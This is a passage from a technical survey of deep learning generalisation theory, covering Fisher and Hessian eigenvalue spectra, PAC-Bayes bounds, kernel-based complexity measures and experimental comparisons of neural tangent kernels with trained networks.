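where the sum runs over the positive eigenvalues. Each direction thus has the one-parameter cost, and zero eigenvalues add nothing. The number of positive eigenvalues is at most N(C − 1) for a softmax classifier with C classes. With 50,000 images and ten classes, that is 450,000, however many parameters the network has.

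The derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic around the trained weights and assumes that the network reproduces its training labels perfectly, so that the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. This assumption is a problem for classifiers because softmax probabilities reach 0 and 1 only as the outputs go to infinity, and the Fisher matrix then shrinks to zero. The sum would vanish for any labels that the network can fit, including random ones. The penalty for the very large weights would have to appear in the remainder, which Sun and Nielsen assume is bounded.

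The Gaussian prior also makes the complexity measure depend on how the network is parameterised. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but changes the eigenvalues. Sun and Nielsen therefore give another version of the measure based on Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to √det F and does not depend on the parameterisation. Since this prior is zero wherever F has a zero eigenvalue, they restrict it to a smaller parameter set where F is invertible. The resulting formula is hard to compute and depends on the chosen set.

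In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Sun and Nielsen still leave experiments and the connection between short descriptions and test error to future work. They argue that a huge network can be simple, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of how well it generalises.

### When the eigenvalues at one point mislead

A zero eigenvalue can mean that the predictions never change along a direction, or only that they change too slowly for a quadratic approximation to detect. Suppose a model predicts θ² and the correct value is 0. The derivative 2θ is zero at θ = 0, so the Fisher eigenvalue there is zero and the formula above gives a complexity penalty of zero. But the loss on N examples is ½Nθ⁴, which rises away from θ = 0. Averaging exp(−½Nθ⁴) over the prior gives a number proportional to N^(−1/4) for large N, so the true penalty grows as ¼ log N, whereas the formula gives a coefficient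 of 0 and BIC gives ½.

Models with such points are called singular, and they include neural networks. A hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero has zero gradient in all those weights, yet changing both sets together changes the output. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces half the parameter count with a "learning coefficient", which is ¼ in this example. The coefficient measures how quickly the volume of well-fitting parameters shrinks as the allowed error falls. Watanabe proved that, to leading order, the average excess test loss of Bayesian prediction is this coefficient divided by N. In general, the eigenvalues at a single point do not determine the coefficient.

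Sun and Nielsen's formula handles directions that are truly flat, but it drops the higher-order terms that make up the whole complexity penalty in the θ² example. They suggest that later work include such terms. Singular learning theory describes a fixed model as N goes to infinity, but Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) object in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* that deep networks often have far more parameters than data.

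### A bound for a randomised network

PAC-Bayes theory uses a similar complexity measure to give a guarantee about test error. The guarantee applies to a randomised network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. Q may depend on the training data and is usually centred on the trained weights. A second distribution P, the prior, must be fixed independently of those data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P.

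*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) uses a version of the theorem due to David McAllester. For any β > ½ and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

test loss ≤ [training loss + (β/N)(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2β)),

where both losses are averages over Q. If the training loss is 0.02, the divergence is 2,000 nats, N = 50,000, β = 2 and δ = 0.05, the test loss is at most 0.13. The ordinary trained network, with its weights fixed at the centre of Q, has no such guarantee.

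The spectrum determines how much the weights can vary at random without raising the training loss much. Let P be Gaussian with variance s in every direction. A small variance in Q along an eigenvector makes KL(Q‖P) large, but a large variance raises the training loss if the eigenvalue is also large. With β = 1 and a quadratic approximation to the loss, the best variance is s/(1 + Nsλ). The divergence and the extra training loss then add up to ½ log(1 + Nsλ) per direction, the same expression as before. Moving the centre of Q from its initial position adds the squared distance divided by 2s, so training that moves the weights a distance of 100 adds 5,000 nats when s = 1.

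Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022), in *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, found that the spectra of trained networks suit this bound. After a sharp initial drop, the eigenvalues of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix fall almost geometrically with rank across an enormous range of values, a pattern they call "sloppy". The correlation matrix of the inputs has the same pattern in typical classification data sets. They illustrate the match with a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

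The bound depends strongly on how fast the eigenvalues decay. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the rest decay geometrically, falling tenfold every 300 ranks. With N = 50,000 and s = 1, about 1,400 eigenvalues exceed 1/(Ns), and the total complexity term is about 3,900 nats. Dividing by N and doubling, as the theorem requires for β = 1, adds 0.16 to the bound. This figure is nearly the same for a network with a million parameters as for one with a hundred million. If instead a million equal eigenvalues have the same sum, the complexity term is about a million nats and the bound is about 40, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

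*Learning Capacity* (2023) describes the same mechanism, in which Q spreads out along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues and the data strongly constrain only a limited number of weight combinations.

Yang and colleagues used the sloppy Hessian to compute non-vacuous bounds analytically. "Non-vacuous" is a modest standard, since a bound of 90% on the error rate would meet it. In 2017, Džiugaitė and Roy had used numerical optimisation to obtain bounds of about 16% for randomised networks trained on a two-class version of MNIST. The networks' actual test error was about 3%. In *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes*, Džiugaitė, Roy and colleagues name large divergences as a main reason many other bounds are vacuous.

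Yang and colleagues also reduced the penalty for moving the centre. They observed that training moves the weights mostly within the space spanned by the Fisher eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. A prior that is wide in those directions and narrow elsewhere gives this movement a small penalty. They built such priors from the data distribution and used numerical optimisation to obtain bounds that they describe as accurate.

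Yang and colleagues argue that networks inherit the decay from the inputs. In support, they prove that the traces of the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are at most a constant times the trace of the input correlation matrix. But a limit on the trace does not ensure fast decay. The two spectra in the calculation have the same trace, yet their complexities differ by a factor of more than 250. Sloppy inputs also cannot fully explain generalisation, because they do not depend on the labels. Any difference in the bound between true and shuffled labels has to come from the trained Hessian, the distance that the weights move or the training loss.

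A singular Fisher matrix is less of a problem for a PAC-Bayes bound than for the description length. The PAC-Bayes theorem does not involve the inverse or determinant of the Fisher matrix, and it holds for every choice of Q. A poor quadratic approximation therefore leads to a poor choice of Q and a looser bound, but the bound remains valid as long as one measures the randomised network's training loss directly. In the θ² example, choosing the variance of Q to suit the actual loss makes it proportional to N^(−1/2), and the KL term then grows as ¼ log N, which has the correct coefficient.

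### A determinant with N rows

The interpolating information criterion (IIC) of Hodgkinson and colleagues avoids the zero determinant by using the NTK, JJᵀ, which need not have any zero eigenvalues when P exceeds N. The criterion comes from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the training labels after averaging over its prior. Hodgkinson and colleagues prove that every overparameterised model satisfying their conditions has a dual model with one dimension per training output and the same marginal likelihood, and the usual approximations to the marginal likelihood work for the dual.

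For a network with one output, the criterion is

IIC = log log[π(θ₀)/π(θ*)] + (1/N) log det(JJᵀ) + (1/N) log κ − log N.

Here π is the prior density, θ₀ is the point where it is highest, and θ* is the point where it is highest among the parameters that fit the data exactly. The factor κ accounts for the curvature of that set of parameters and the shape of the prior. A lower IIC means a higher marginal likelihood.

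The criterion depends on the labels through θ*. If the model is linear in its parameters and the prior is Gaussian with variance 1, the logarithm of π(θ₀)/π(θ*) is ½yᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹y, half the score in Arora and colleagues' bound. For the small NTK with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the determinant is 1. Without the curvature term, which is the same for all labels in a linear model, the criterion is −1.39 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.22 for (1, −1). Lower values favour the kernel, and the value is lower here for the labels closer to the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue.

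Small eigenvalues lower the determinant term of the criterion but raise the first term. Dividing the smaller eigenvalue in this example by 10 lowers the determinant term by 1.15 for any labels, and raises the first term by 1.25 for the labels (1, 1) and by 2.30 for (1, −1). The total therefore barely changes for (1, 1) but rises by 1.14 for (1, −1). A small log-determinant is a good sign only if the target has little weight along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Multiplying the kernel by a constant doesn't change the criterion, because the two terms shift by equal and opposite amounts.

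The theory requires a smooth model that fits the data exactly and a Jacobian J that has full rank at every exact fit. A repeated training image violates the rank condition because it gives J two identical rows, which makes the log-determinant minus infinity. The criterion also excludes classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, because no finite weights bring that loss to zero. Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest instead using the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

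Even where the conditions hold, the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training labels were under the prior, which is related to test error but different from it. A follow-up, *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), uses the criterion in reverse, to derive which NTK matrices to expect in networks that fit their data exactly. It also notes that in such networks, the derivative of the parameters with respect to the labels must be a right inverse of J. A small NTK eigenvalue therefore means that a little label noise along its eigenvector moves the parameters a long way, a sensitivity that the log-determinant alone does not account for.

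### Counting distinguishable networks

In 2021, in work on quantum neural networks, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues proposed an effective dimension that describes the whole parameter space, whereas the measures above describe a network at its trained weights. It approximates the number of distinguishable models by counting the small balls needed to cover the space, with distances measured by the Fisher matrix. Covering a direction of length 1 and eigenvalue λ takes about 1 + √λ/ε balls of radius ε. The direction then contributes log(1 + √λ/ε) / log(1/ε) to the dimension. For ε = 0.01, eigenvalues of 1, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ contribute 1.00, 0.15 and 0.002.

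Abbas and colleagues' generalisation bound requires the logarithm of the Fisher matrix to vary smoothly over the parameter space. That logarithm does not exist if an eigenvalue is zero, so the proof excludes overparameterised networks. Datres, Leonardi and colleagues, in *A two-scale Complexity Measure for Deep Learning Models* (published at NeurIPS 2024), removed the requirement. They divide the parameter space into cubes of side ε^ζ, where ζ is between 0 and 1, and cover each cube separately, treating eigenvalues below a threshold as if they equalled it. Their two-scale effective dimension is

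ζP + (1 − ζ) log E[det(I + ε^(ζ−1) F̂^(1/2))] / |log ε^(ζ−1)|,

where E is an average over the parameter space and F̂ is the Fisher matrix, rescaled so that its average trace is P. With ζ = 0, this is close to Abbas and colleagues' measure.

The theorem requires ζ to be at least 2/3. The first term is then at least two thirds of the parameter count, or about 667,000 for a network with a million parameters, even if almost all the eigenvalues are zero. Datres and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is non-vacuous only when there are enough data for the model to be underparameterised. The proof also assumes that the predicted distribution varies smoothly with the parameters and that its density stays between two positive constants.

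A better proof could not make this type of bound useful for very large networks, because it bounds the largest gap between training and test error over all parameter values. If a network is flexible enough to fit the training set and be wrong almost everywhere else, some parameter value does this, and the bound must cover it even if training never finds it. The effective dimension also averages over all parameters and uses labels drawn from the model, so it has the same value for true and shuffled training labels.

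In their experiments, Datres and colleagues set ζ = 0, which the theorem does not cover, and compared the measure with training loss in networks of about 1,000 to 10,000 parameters. Among three networks of about 1,000 parameters on a forest-cover data set, the one with a two-unit bottleneck had the lowest dimension, as the researchers expected for a less expressive network. The order of the other two by dimension depended on ε, and their order by training loss depended on the number of examples (10,000 or 100,000). These results support the measure as a guide to how well a network can fit data, but the experiments did not test generalisation.

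### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, measure complexity with the Fisher–Rao norm, which requires no determinants or inverses. Its square, θᵀFθ, is the sum of each eigenvalue of F times the squared component of the weights θ along its eigenvector. Components along eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues add nothing, whatever their size. Liang and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike common measures of sharpness, stays the same when two sets of weights compute the same function.

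For ReLU networks without biases, the norm has a surprisingly simple form. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant multiplies the output by that constant. If there are L hidden layers, and so L + 1 layers of weights, it follows that the inner product of θ with the gradient of the output is (L + 1)f. Therefore

θᵀFθ = (L + 1)² × average of (f × ∂loss/∂f)².

For squared loss, with labels drawn from the model's own distribution with noise variance 1, the squared norm equals (L + 1)² times the mean square of the output, an expression that no longer contains the spectrum. A network with two hidden layers that fits labels of ±1 exactly has a squared norm of 9 on its training data, whether the labels are true or random. If the norm is computed with the observed labels instead of drawn ones, it is 0 in both cases. So for networks that fit their data under squared loss, the norm on the training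 set cannot explain generalisation.

Liang and colleagues proved a generalisation bound for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. If the norm is at most (L + 1)γ, the Rademacher complexity is at most γ√(p/N), where p is the number of input values. Depth enters only through the factor L + 1, and width does not enter at all. This is not very surprising, because a deep linear network only computes a linear function of its p inputs.

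For ReLU networks, their bound has an extra term that does not shrink as N grows. It measures how far functions with a small Fisher–Rao norm can be from functions that also satisfy a stricter limit, such as one on the spectral norm (based on the largest singular value of each weight matrix). If a network can fit random ±1 labels while keeping its outputs between −1 and 1, all those fits satisfy the same limit on the Fisher–Rao norm. The Rademacher complexity therefore stays high, and the extra term cannot be small.

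The experiments measured the Fisher–Rao norm on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss, under which the norm also depends on the network's confidence. As the width of networks with two hidden layers grew from 200 to 1,000, the norm computed from observed labels fell along with the generalisation gap. It also tended to rise with the gap as more labels were randomised. In one comparison, it was 22.7 with true labels and 36.0 with random ones, a ratio of 0.63. The spectral norm had almost the same ratio, 0.66, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer the Fisher–Rao norm.

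Based on their experiments, Liang and colleagues suggested that the norm approaches a limit as the width M grows. Karakida and colleagues calculated this limit for random weights. The trace of F is proportional to M and the variance of each weight is proportional to 1/M, so their product does not depend on the width. For a network with L layers of weights and equal layer widths, their formula is σ²(L − 1)Cκ₁, where σ²/M is the weight variance and κ₁ comes from the average eigenvalue.

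This calculation treats the weights as independent of the gradients, which they are not. For ReLU networks without biases, Liang and colleagues' exact identity gives a value L times as large. The limit still does not depend on the width, but neither calculation involves the training labels.

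## Fixed-kernel predictions tested on trained networks

The test-error formula describes kernel regression, so it gives a trained network's error only if the network predicts as a kernel machine would, which is Step 3 of the claim. The most direct check is to compare the network's test error with that of kernel regression on the network's own NTK. If the two differ, the formula will mispredict the network's error even if it is exact for the kernel.

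### Wide networks on small problems

The formula predicts test error well for networks close to the infinite-width limit. Canatar and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 50,000 hidden units on a linear function of 25 inputs, at several levels of label noise. The networks' test errors matched both NTK regression and the formula until the training sets became large. Beyond that point, random differences between the initial networks, an effect of their finite width, add to the error. The close match on MNIST and CIFAR-10 described earlier was between the formula and kernel regression, not trained networks.

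Simon and colleagues used much narrower networks, with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units. The targets were NTK eigenfunctions on a circle, a sphere and strings of bits, together with two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In every case the predicted learnabilities and test errors agreed well with those of the trained networks. On a circle of ten points, the networks' learnabilities also summed to approximately N, as the conservation law requires of a kernel machine. The agreement held when Simon and colleagues repeated one experiment at widths down to 20.

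Surprisingly, a theory of infinitely wide networks works at width 20. Small training sets probably helped, since some comparisons used only 8 or 64 examples, and a network can fit so few examples without its weights changing much.

Simon and colleagues also used the formula to explain the "deep bootstrap", a pattern that Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2020. If training stops after a given number of steps, the test error barely depends on the size of the training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. In kernel regression, a ridge δ acts much like stopping after a time proportional to N/δ. Early in training, the term δ/κ dominates the equation for κ, so κ is about δ/N and the error depends only on the training time. The resulting curves for kernel regression on two-class MNIST look very similar to those of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on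 CIFAR-10. Because the two experiments used different models and data, the resemblance supports the explanation only qualitatively.

### Forecasting the error of a network's kernel

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested the theory on the empirical NTKs of full-size ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. Some networks had random weights, and others were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new random output layer. Wei and colleagues ran kernel ridge regression on five image datasets and estimated its test error by generalised cross-validation. Over a wide range of sample sizes and ridges, more than 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the actual squared error, in both absolute and relative terms.

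These estimates are for the error of kernel regression, not of the network. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained networks by continuing to train all the weights on the new images. The table gives the share of test images that each method misclassified.

| Network | Images | Regression on its last layer | Regression on its NTK | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
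| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Flowers-102 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-101 | Food-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

The NTK comes much closer to the fine-tuned network than the last layer does, but even a perfect prediction of the kernel's error rate would overstate the network's by 19% to 56%. The pretrained kernels' accuracy also comes from features the networks learned from ImageNet. That training did not use the new labels, so the kernels are fixed in the sense the theory requires.

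The study also found that the eigenvalues predict error less reliably without the labels. Wei and colleagues tested an estimate based on the spectrum alone, choosing its two free parameters to best fit the observed errors. For a random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the correlation between this estimate and the actual error was 0.08. For the pretrained networks it ranged from 0.67 to 0.98. The correlation for cross-validation was at least 0.979 in every case.

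An estimate based on the length of the fitted weight vector divided by √N did even worse, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.79. Without a ridge, this quantity equals √(yᵀK⁻¹y/N), the same form as the main term in Arora and colleagues' bound. For the random ResNet-18, it grew with N while the test error fell, so a bound of this form would move in the wrong direction as N increases.

Eigenvalues alone do not explain why pretraining improved the kernels. On CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues estimated that the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.48) for the kernel of a randomly initialised ResNet-34 and as i^(−1.26) for that of a pretrained one. The slower decay gives the pretrained kernel a higher effective dimension, which implies worse generalisation under many complexity measures, but its eigenfunctions are much better aligned with the labels. With the best ridge parameter, ten times as much data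 reduced the squared error by 25% for the pretrained kernel and by 3% for the random one.

Wei and colleagues proved that cross-validation is accurate for kernel regression whenever a local version of the Marchenko–Pastur law holds. They could check this condition only indirectly for their images, and the theorem does not cover fine-tuned networks.

### Finite networks against their infinite-width kernels

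Whether a network outperforms its kernel depends on the architecture. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, trained three types of ReLU network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared them with exact regression on the infinite-width NTK. The networks in the table used squared loss, a small learning rate and no regularisation. The convolutional networks had eight layers with 512 channels each.

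| Architecture | Network's test accuracy | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three layers of width 2,048 | 46.2% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened before the output | 60.7% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, averaged over the image before the output | 80.6% | 77.0% |

The comparison slightly favours the kernels, because Lee and colleagues tuned the ridge for each of them. But most of the fully connected network's deficit arises because its predictions depend partly on its random initial weights. Averaging the predictions of several networks brought the accuracy up to the kernel's level. For these networks, the kernel seems to describe the average prediction well but a single network's poorly. For the third architecture, averaging instead increased the network's lead over the kernel.

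Lee and colleagues found that two common training practices, large learning rates and weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights), break the correspondence between networks and their kernels, even when the networks are wide. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the ridge in NTK regression in effect pulls them back towards their initial values. Combining weight decay with early stopping raised the accuracy of the flattened convolutional networks by another 10 to 15 percentage points, which made them more accurate than their kernel.

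A finite network's kernel can also behave differently from the infinite-width one. Lee and colleagues linearised their networks, replacing each with its first-order approximation around the initial weights, so that the kernel stayed fixed during training. The linearised averaging network had not reached 90% training accuracy after more than 10 million steps, and its test accuracy was about 70%. Averaging over the 1,024 positions in the image makes the kernel's condition number 1,024 times larger, so parts of the error decay extremely slowly.

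### How fast the error falls with more data

Differences in accuracy at one sample size can reflect tuning, and which of two methods is more accurate can change with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran therefore compared whole learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, and fitted a power law to its classification error as a function of the sample size N. The network and its kernels used the same optimiser, squared loss and NTK parameterisation, so they would coincide at infinite width.

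| Model | Exponent | Reduction in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 51% |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 39% |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 35% |

At these rates, a thousandfold increase in data would nearly double the ratio of the infinite kernel's error to the network's, so no constant correction to the kernel's prediction could remove the gap. Earlier studies had found that networks improve faster than their empirical NTKs, but had not established whether networks also improve faster than the infinite-width kernel.

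Vyas and colleagues checked whether their training choices had caused the gap. The network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 when they changed the learning rate, used the full data set at each step, removed momentum or trained to convergence. The infinite kernel's exponent never exceeded 0.22.

Making the network wider does not quickly close the gap either. The exponent was 0.276 at width 16 and 0.279 at width 1,024. Since the network must eventually behave like its kernel as it widens, more width must at some point increase its error. Vyas and colleagues observed this with a fixed sample size of 4,000, where the error first fell with width and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 training images, where they could train networks with widths of up to 4,096. Lee and colleagues had also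 found that an intermediate width was best for flattened convolutional networks under the NTK parameterisation.

According to Vyas and colleagues, the equivalence with the kernel applies when the network's width is much larger than the number of training examples. In most practical networks the width is much smaller than the number of examples, although the networks still have enough parameters to fit all the data. Some theories let the NTK change during training but hold its higher-order analogues fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that these analogues also changed significantly, and that using their initial values was not enough to match the network's performance.

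The experiments covered two-class problems with small images, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every data set or architecture behaves the same way. But the results show that the initial kernel does not always determine a network's learning curve.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

The initial kernel may still show which tasks are harder for a network to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, kept the inputs fixed and varied the labels. They measured a target's alignment by the average of f(x)Θ(x, x′)f(x′) over pairs of inputs, which equals the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues weighted by the target's power along each eigenfunction. For the small NTK with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the alignment is 1.25 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.25 for the labels (1, −1).

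Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks ranging from small models to a ResNet-18, along with their linearised versions, on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the sign of one of the NTK's eigenfunctions. Validation accuracy fell steadily as the eigenvalue decreased, for both the networks and the linearised models. The networks also took longer to fit eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues, and their weights moved further. But the linearised models were much more accurate than the networks, so a kernel-based prediction would have ranked the tasks correctly but greatly overestimated the networks' accuracy on each one.

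The gap reversed when the labels depended on which side of a plane the input lay. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the initial kernel to rank orientations of the plane by alignment. Convolutional networks again did better on the orientations with higher alignment, but this time they greatly outperformed their linearised versions. Within each family of tasks, alignment therefore predicted which tasks the network would do better on, but not whether it would outperform its kernel.

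The size of the gap also depends on the amount of data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on natural labels, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. Some networks did much better than their linearised versions, but mostly with larger training sets. With fewer examples, the weights ended up closer to their initial values, where the linear approximation is more accurate. This fits Simon and colleagues' finding that fixed-kernel predictions agreed well with the results of narrow networks trained on very few examples.

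The initial kernel also predicted the order correctly, but not the size of the differences, in Karkada and colleagues' experiment with Hermite polynomials. The order can be enough for choosing between candidates, as in transfer learning and architecture search, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists among the practical uses of empirical NTKs.

### Using the kernel after training

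Step 3 could also refer to the kernel of the trained network, and this version does much better. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on N examples, extracted each network's final NTK and fitted a new kernel model to the same examples. The kernel model's learning curve was very close to the network's. The kernel model starts from zero and does not include the trained network's output, so this match is not guaranteed by construction.

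Such a kernel has already adapted to the labels it is then fitted to. But Vyas and colleagues also fitted each kernel to N fresh examples, and the curve was again similar. The fresh labels had not shaped the kernel, so the formula suits this version better, although it uses twice as much data in total.

However, every point on this learning curve has a different kernel. When Vyas and colleagues fixed the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 examples and varied only the number of examples used to fit it, the exponents were about 0.10, far below the network's 0.307. They also fitted a series of trained kernels to 500 examples each, and these kernels kept improving as the network's training set grew to about a million. A theory of the network's learning curve would therefore have to predict how the kernel depends on N, whereas the fixed-kernel formula takes the kernel as given.

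A trained kernel can also generalise worse than the initial one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the sign of the 400th eigenfunction of its initial NTK. A linear model using the trained kernel fitted the data much faster than one using the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower and comparable to the network's. In both studies, the trained kernel reproduced the network's performance, whether training had improved the kernel or made it worse.

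### In-context learning with a fixed kernel

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) applied the test-error formula to in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. This ability is usually associated with large language models.

The study used a simple version of the problem, with numbers instead of text. Each prompt contains L pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is β·xᵢ plus noise, followed by a new input x. The model has to predict β·x, and the vector β defines the task. During training, β always comes from a fixed pool of T vectors, so the best strategy on the training distribution is to work out which vectors in the pool fit the prompt. This memorising solution does badly on new tasks, where the best strategy is to run ridge regression on the pairs in the prompt.

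A kernel machine can learn either solution by treating the whole prompt as one input vector. The main part of the ridge solution is proportional to the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ·x), a polynomial of degree three in the prompt's entries. The memorising solution contains almost the same polynomial plus terms of higher degree, which depend on the finer statistics of the pool. Because the relevant eigenvalues fall with degree, the formula predicts that the kernel first learns the average task, then the degree-three term, and finally the higher terms. Its error on new tasks should fall as it learns the degree-three term and rise as it learns the higher ones.

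For five-dimensional inputs, seven pairs per prompt and a pool of 16 tasks, the predicted errors closely matched those of kernel regression for up to 50,000 training prompts. Kernel regression could not reach the third phase, so Turnbull and Simon looked for it in random-feature networks trained in the lazy regime. The error on new tasks fell between roughly 100,000 and a million prompts and rose again after about ten million. In another experiment, they used just four three-dimensional tasks with a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The lazy network generalised to new tasks and had not memorised the pool after a billion prompts.

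These results show that this form of in-context learning does not require feature learning, though Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes it more efficient. It remains unclear whether transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn it in the same way. Turnbull and Simon used transformers to test the narrower prediction that memorisation depends on how far the pool of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution.

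Twelve-layer transformers were trained on pools of 256 tasks that had the same mean and covariance but different fourth-order statistics, which measure how heavy the tails of the distribution are. All the transformers first approached the ridge solution. Those trained on an ordinary random pool then began to memorise. Reducing the fourth-order statistics to 30% of their usual size delayed memorisation, and when they were reduced to zero, the transformer kept generalising throughout training. The transformers therefore learned in the order that the kernel theory predicts, but the experiment did not test the formula's values for their error.

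### The range of the fixed-kernel description

The initial kernel has accurately predicted a network's actual test error mainly for small training sets or very wide networks. Small learning rates and no weight decay also matter. Width alone does not guarantee accurate predictions, because a network of a given width can depart from its kernel as the training set grows. Lavie and colleagues add that even an infinitely wide network can learn features, depending on how its initial weights and learning rate scale with width.

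The kernel's ranking of targets holds over a wider range, including some networks that learn features. But most of the evidence comes from constructed targets, such as eigenfunctions, planes, polynomials and synthetic regression tasks. It is much less certain that the initial kernel would correctly rank a varied set of natural tasks, whose labels may differ in ways that only feature learning can exploit.

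## Spectra measured while networks train

Vyas and colleagues found that regression on a trained network's NTK performs about as well as the network, and the same holds for a problem in materials science. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) trained a network to predict, from chemical composition alone, the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The network's average error was 2.1 kelvin, compared with 2.2 for regression on the trained NTK and 21.7 for regression on the initial NTK. Predicting zero for every material would give an error of about 17.5 kelvin, so a larger ridge would probably have narrowed the gap only slightly. Training must therefore change the kernel in a useful way, and several studies have followed the spectrum during training to see how.

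### Measuring the spectrum on a subsample

To avoid diagonalising the full Fisher matrix, researchers take a sample of n inputs, compute the gradient of each of the network's C outputs on each input, and diagonalise the dual matrix, which has nC rows. They repeat this at several points during training. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (Baratin, George and colleagues, 2020) used 100 images and ten classes, so its matrix had 1,000 rows. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 images for a network with 270,000 parameters.

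For large models, even the Jacobian J of a small sample does not fit in memory. Lin (2025) calculates in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that it would take up 40,000 gigabytes for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters. Lin uses the Lanczos algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by Jᵀ and then by J without storing either matrix. About 2k such products give good approximations to the top k eigenvectors, but the rest of the spectrum remains unknown.

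A small sample gives a much better estimate of the largest eigenvalues than of the tail. A parameter change that affects only one image in 1,000 will go undetected in 90% of samples of 100 images. Baratin and colleagues found very similar spectra for batches of training and test images, so their main results probably do not depend on which images they drew. Bauer and colleagues found that their histogram of eigenvalues stabilised as they added images. But with ten classes, 1,500 images give at most 1,500 × 9 = 13,500 non-zero Fisher eigenvalues, so at least 95% of the network's 270,000 eigenvalues are zero in this estimate, whatever their values on the full data set.

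### Fewer directions, closer to the labels

Baratin and colleagues trained VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. By the time it reached 100% training accuracy, its largest and average NTK eigenvalues had both grown more than a hundredfold. The larger eigenvalues grew faster than the smaller ones, so the spectrum became more uneven.

The effective rank measures how equal the eigenvalues are. Each eigenvalue is divided by the sum of them all to give its share, and the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. Four equal eigenvalues have an effective rank of 4, while four with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an effective rank of 1.8. In VGG19, the effective rank fell early in training to less than 10% of its initial value, and the largest 40 of the 1,000 eigenvalues came to make up more than 70% of the total.

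The eigenvectors also turned towards the labels. A common measure of this is kernel alignment, a normalised version of the measure that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used,

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the kernel matrix K. It reaches 1 when K is a multiple of yyᵀ. Baratin and colleagues used a centred version, which first removes the average from the kernel's features. For the small NTK with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the uncentred alignment is 0.94 for the labels (1, 1) and 0.19 for (1, −1). Multiplying the larger eigenvalue by ten changes these to 0.95 and 0.07. Stretching a kernel along its top eigenvector therefore helps only labels that already lie close to that eigenvector. In VGG19, the alignment with the true labels rose as training went on, for test images as well as training images.

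When Baratin and colleagues randomised many of the training labels, test accuracy first rose and then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. The kernel's effective rank stayed low while test accuracy improved, then rose again once overfitting began. In another experiment, they added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 correctly labelled ones, and the kernel's alignment grew faster and reached a higher level on the correctly labelled digits.

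Most of the change in the kernel comes early in training. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer network, during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). Their measure of the distance between two kernels ignores overall scale, so doubling a kernel does not count as a change. The kernel changed rapidly for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then at a steady rate.

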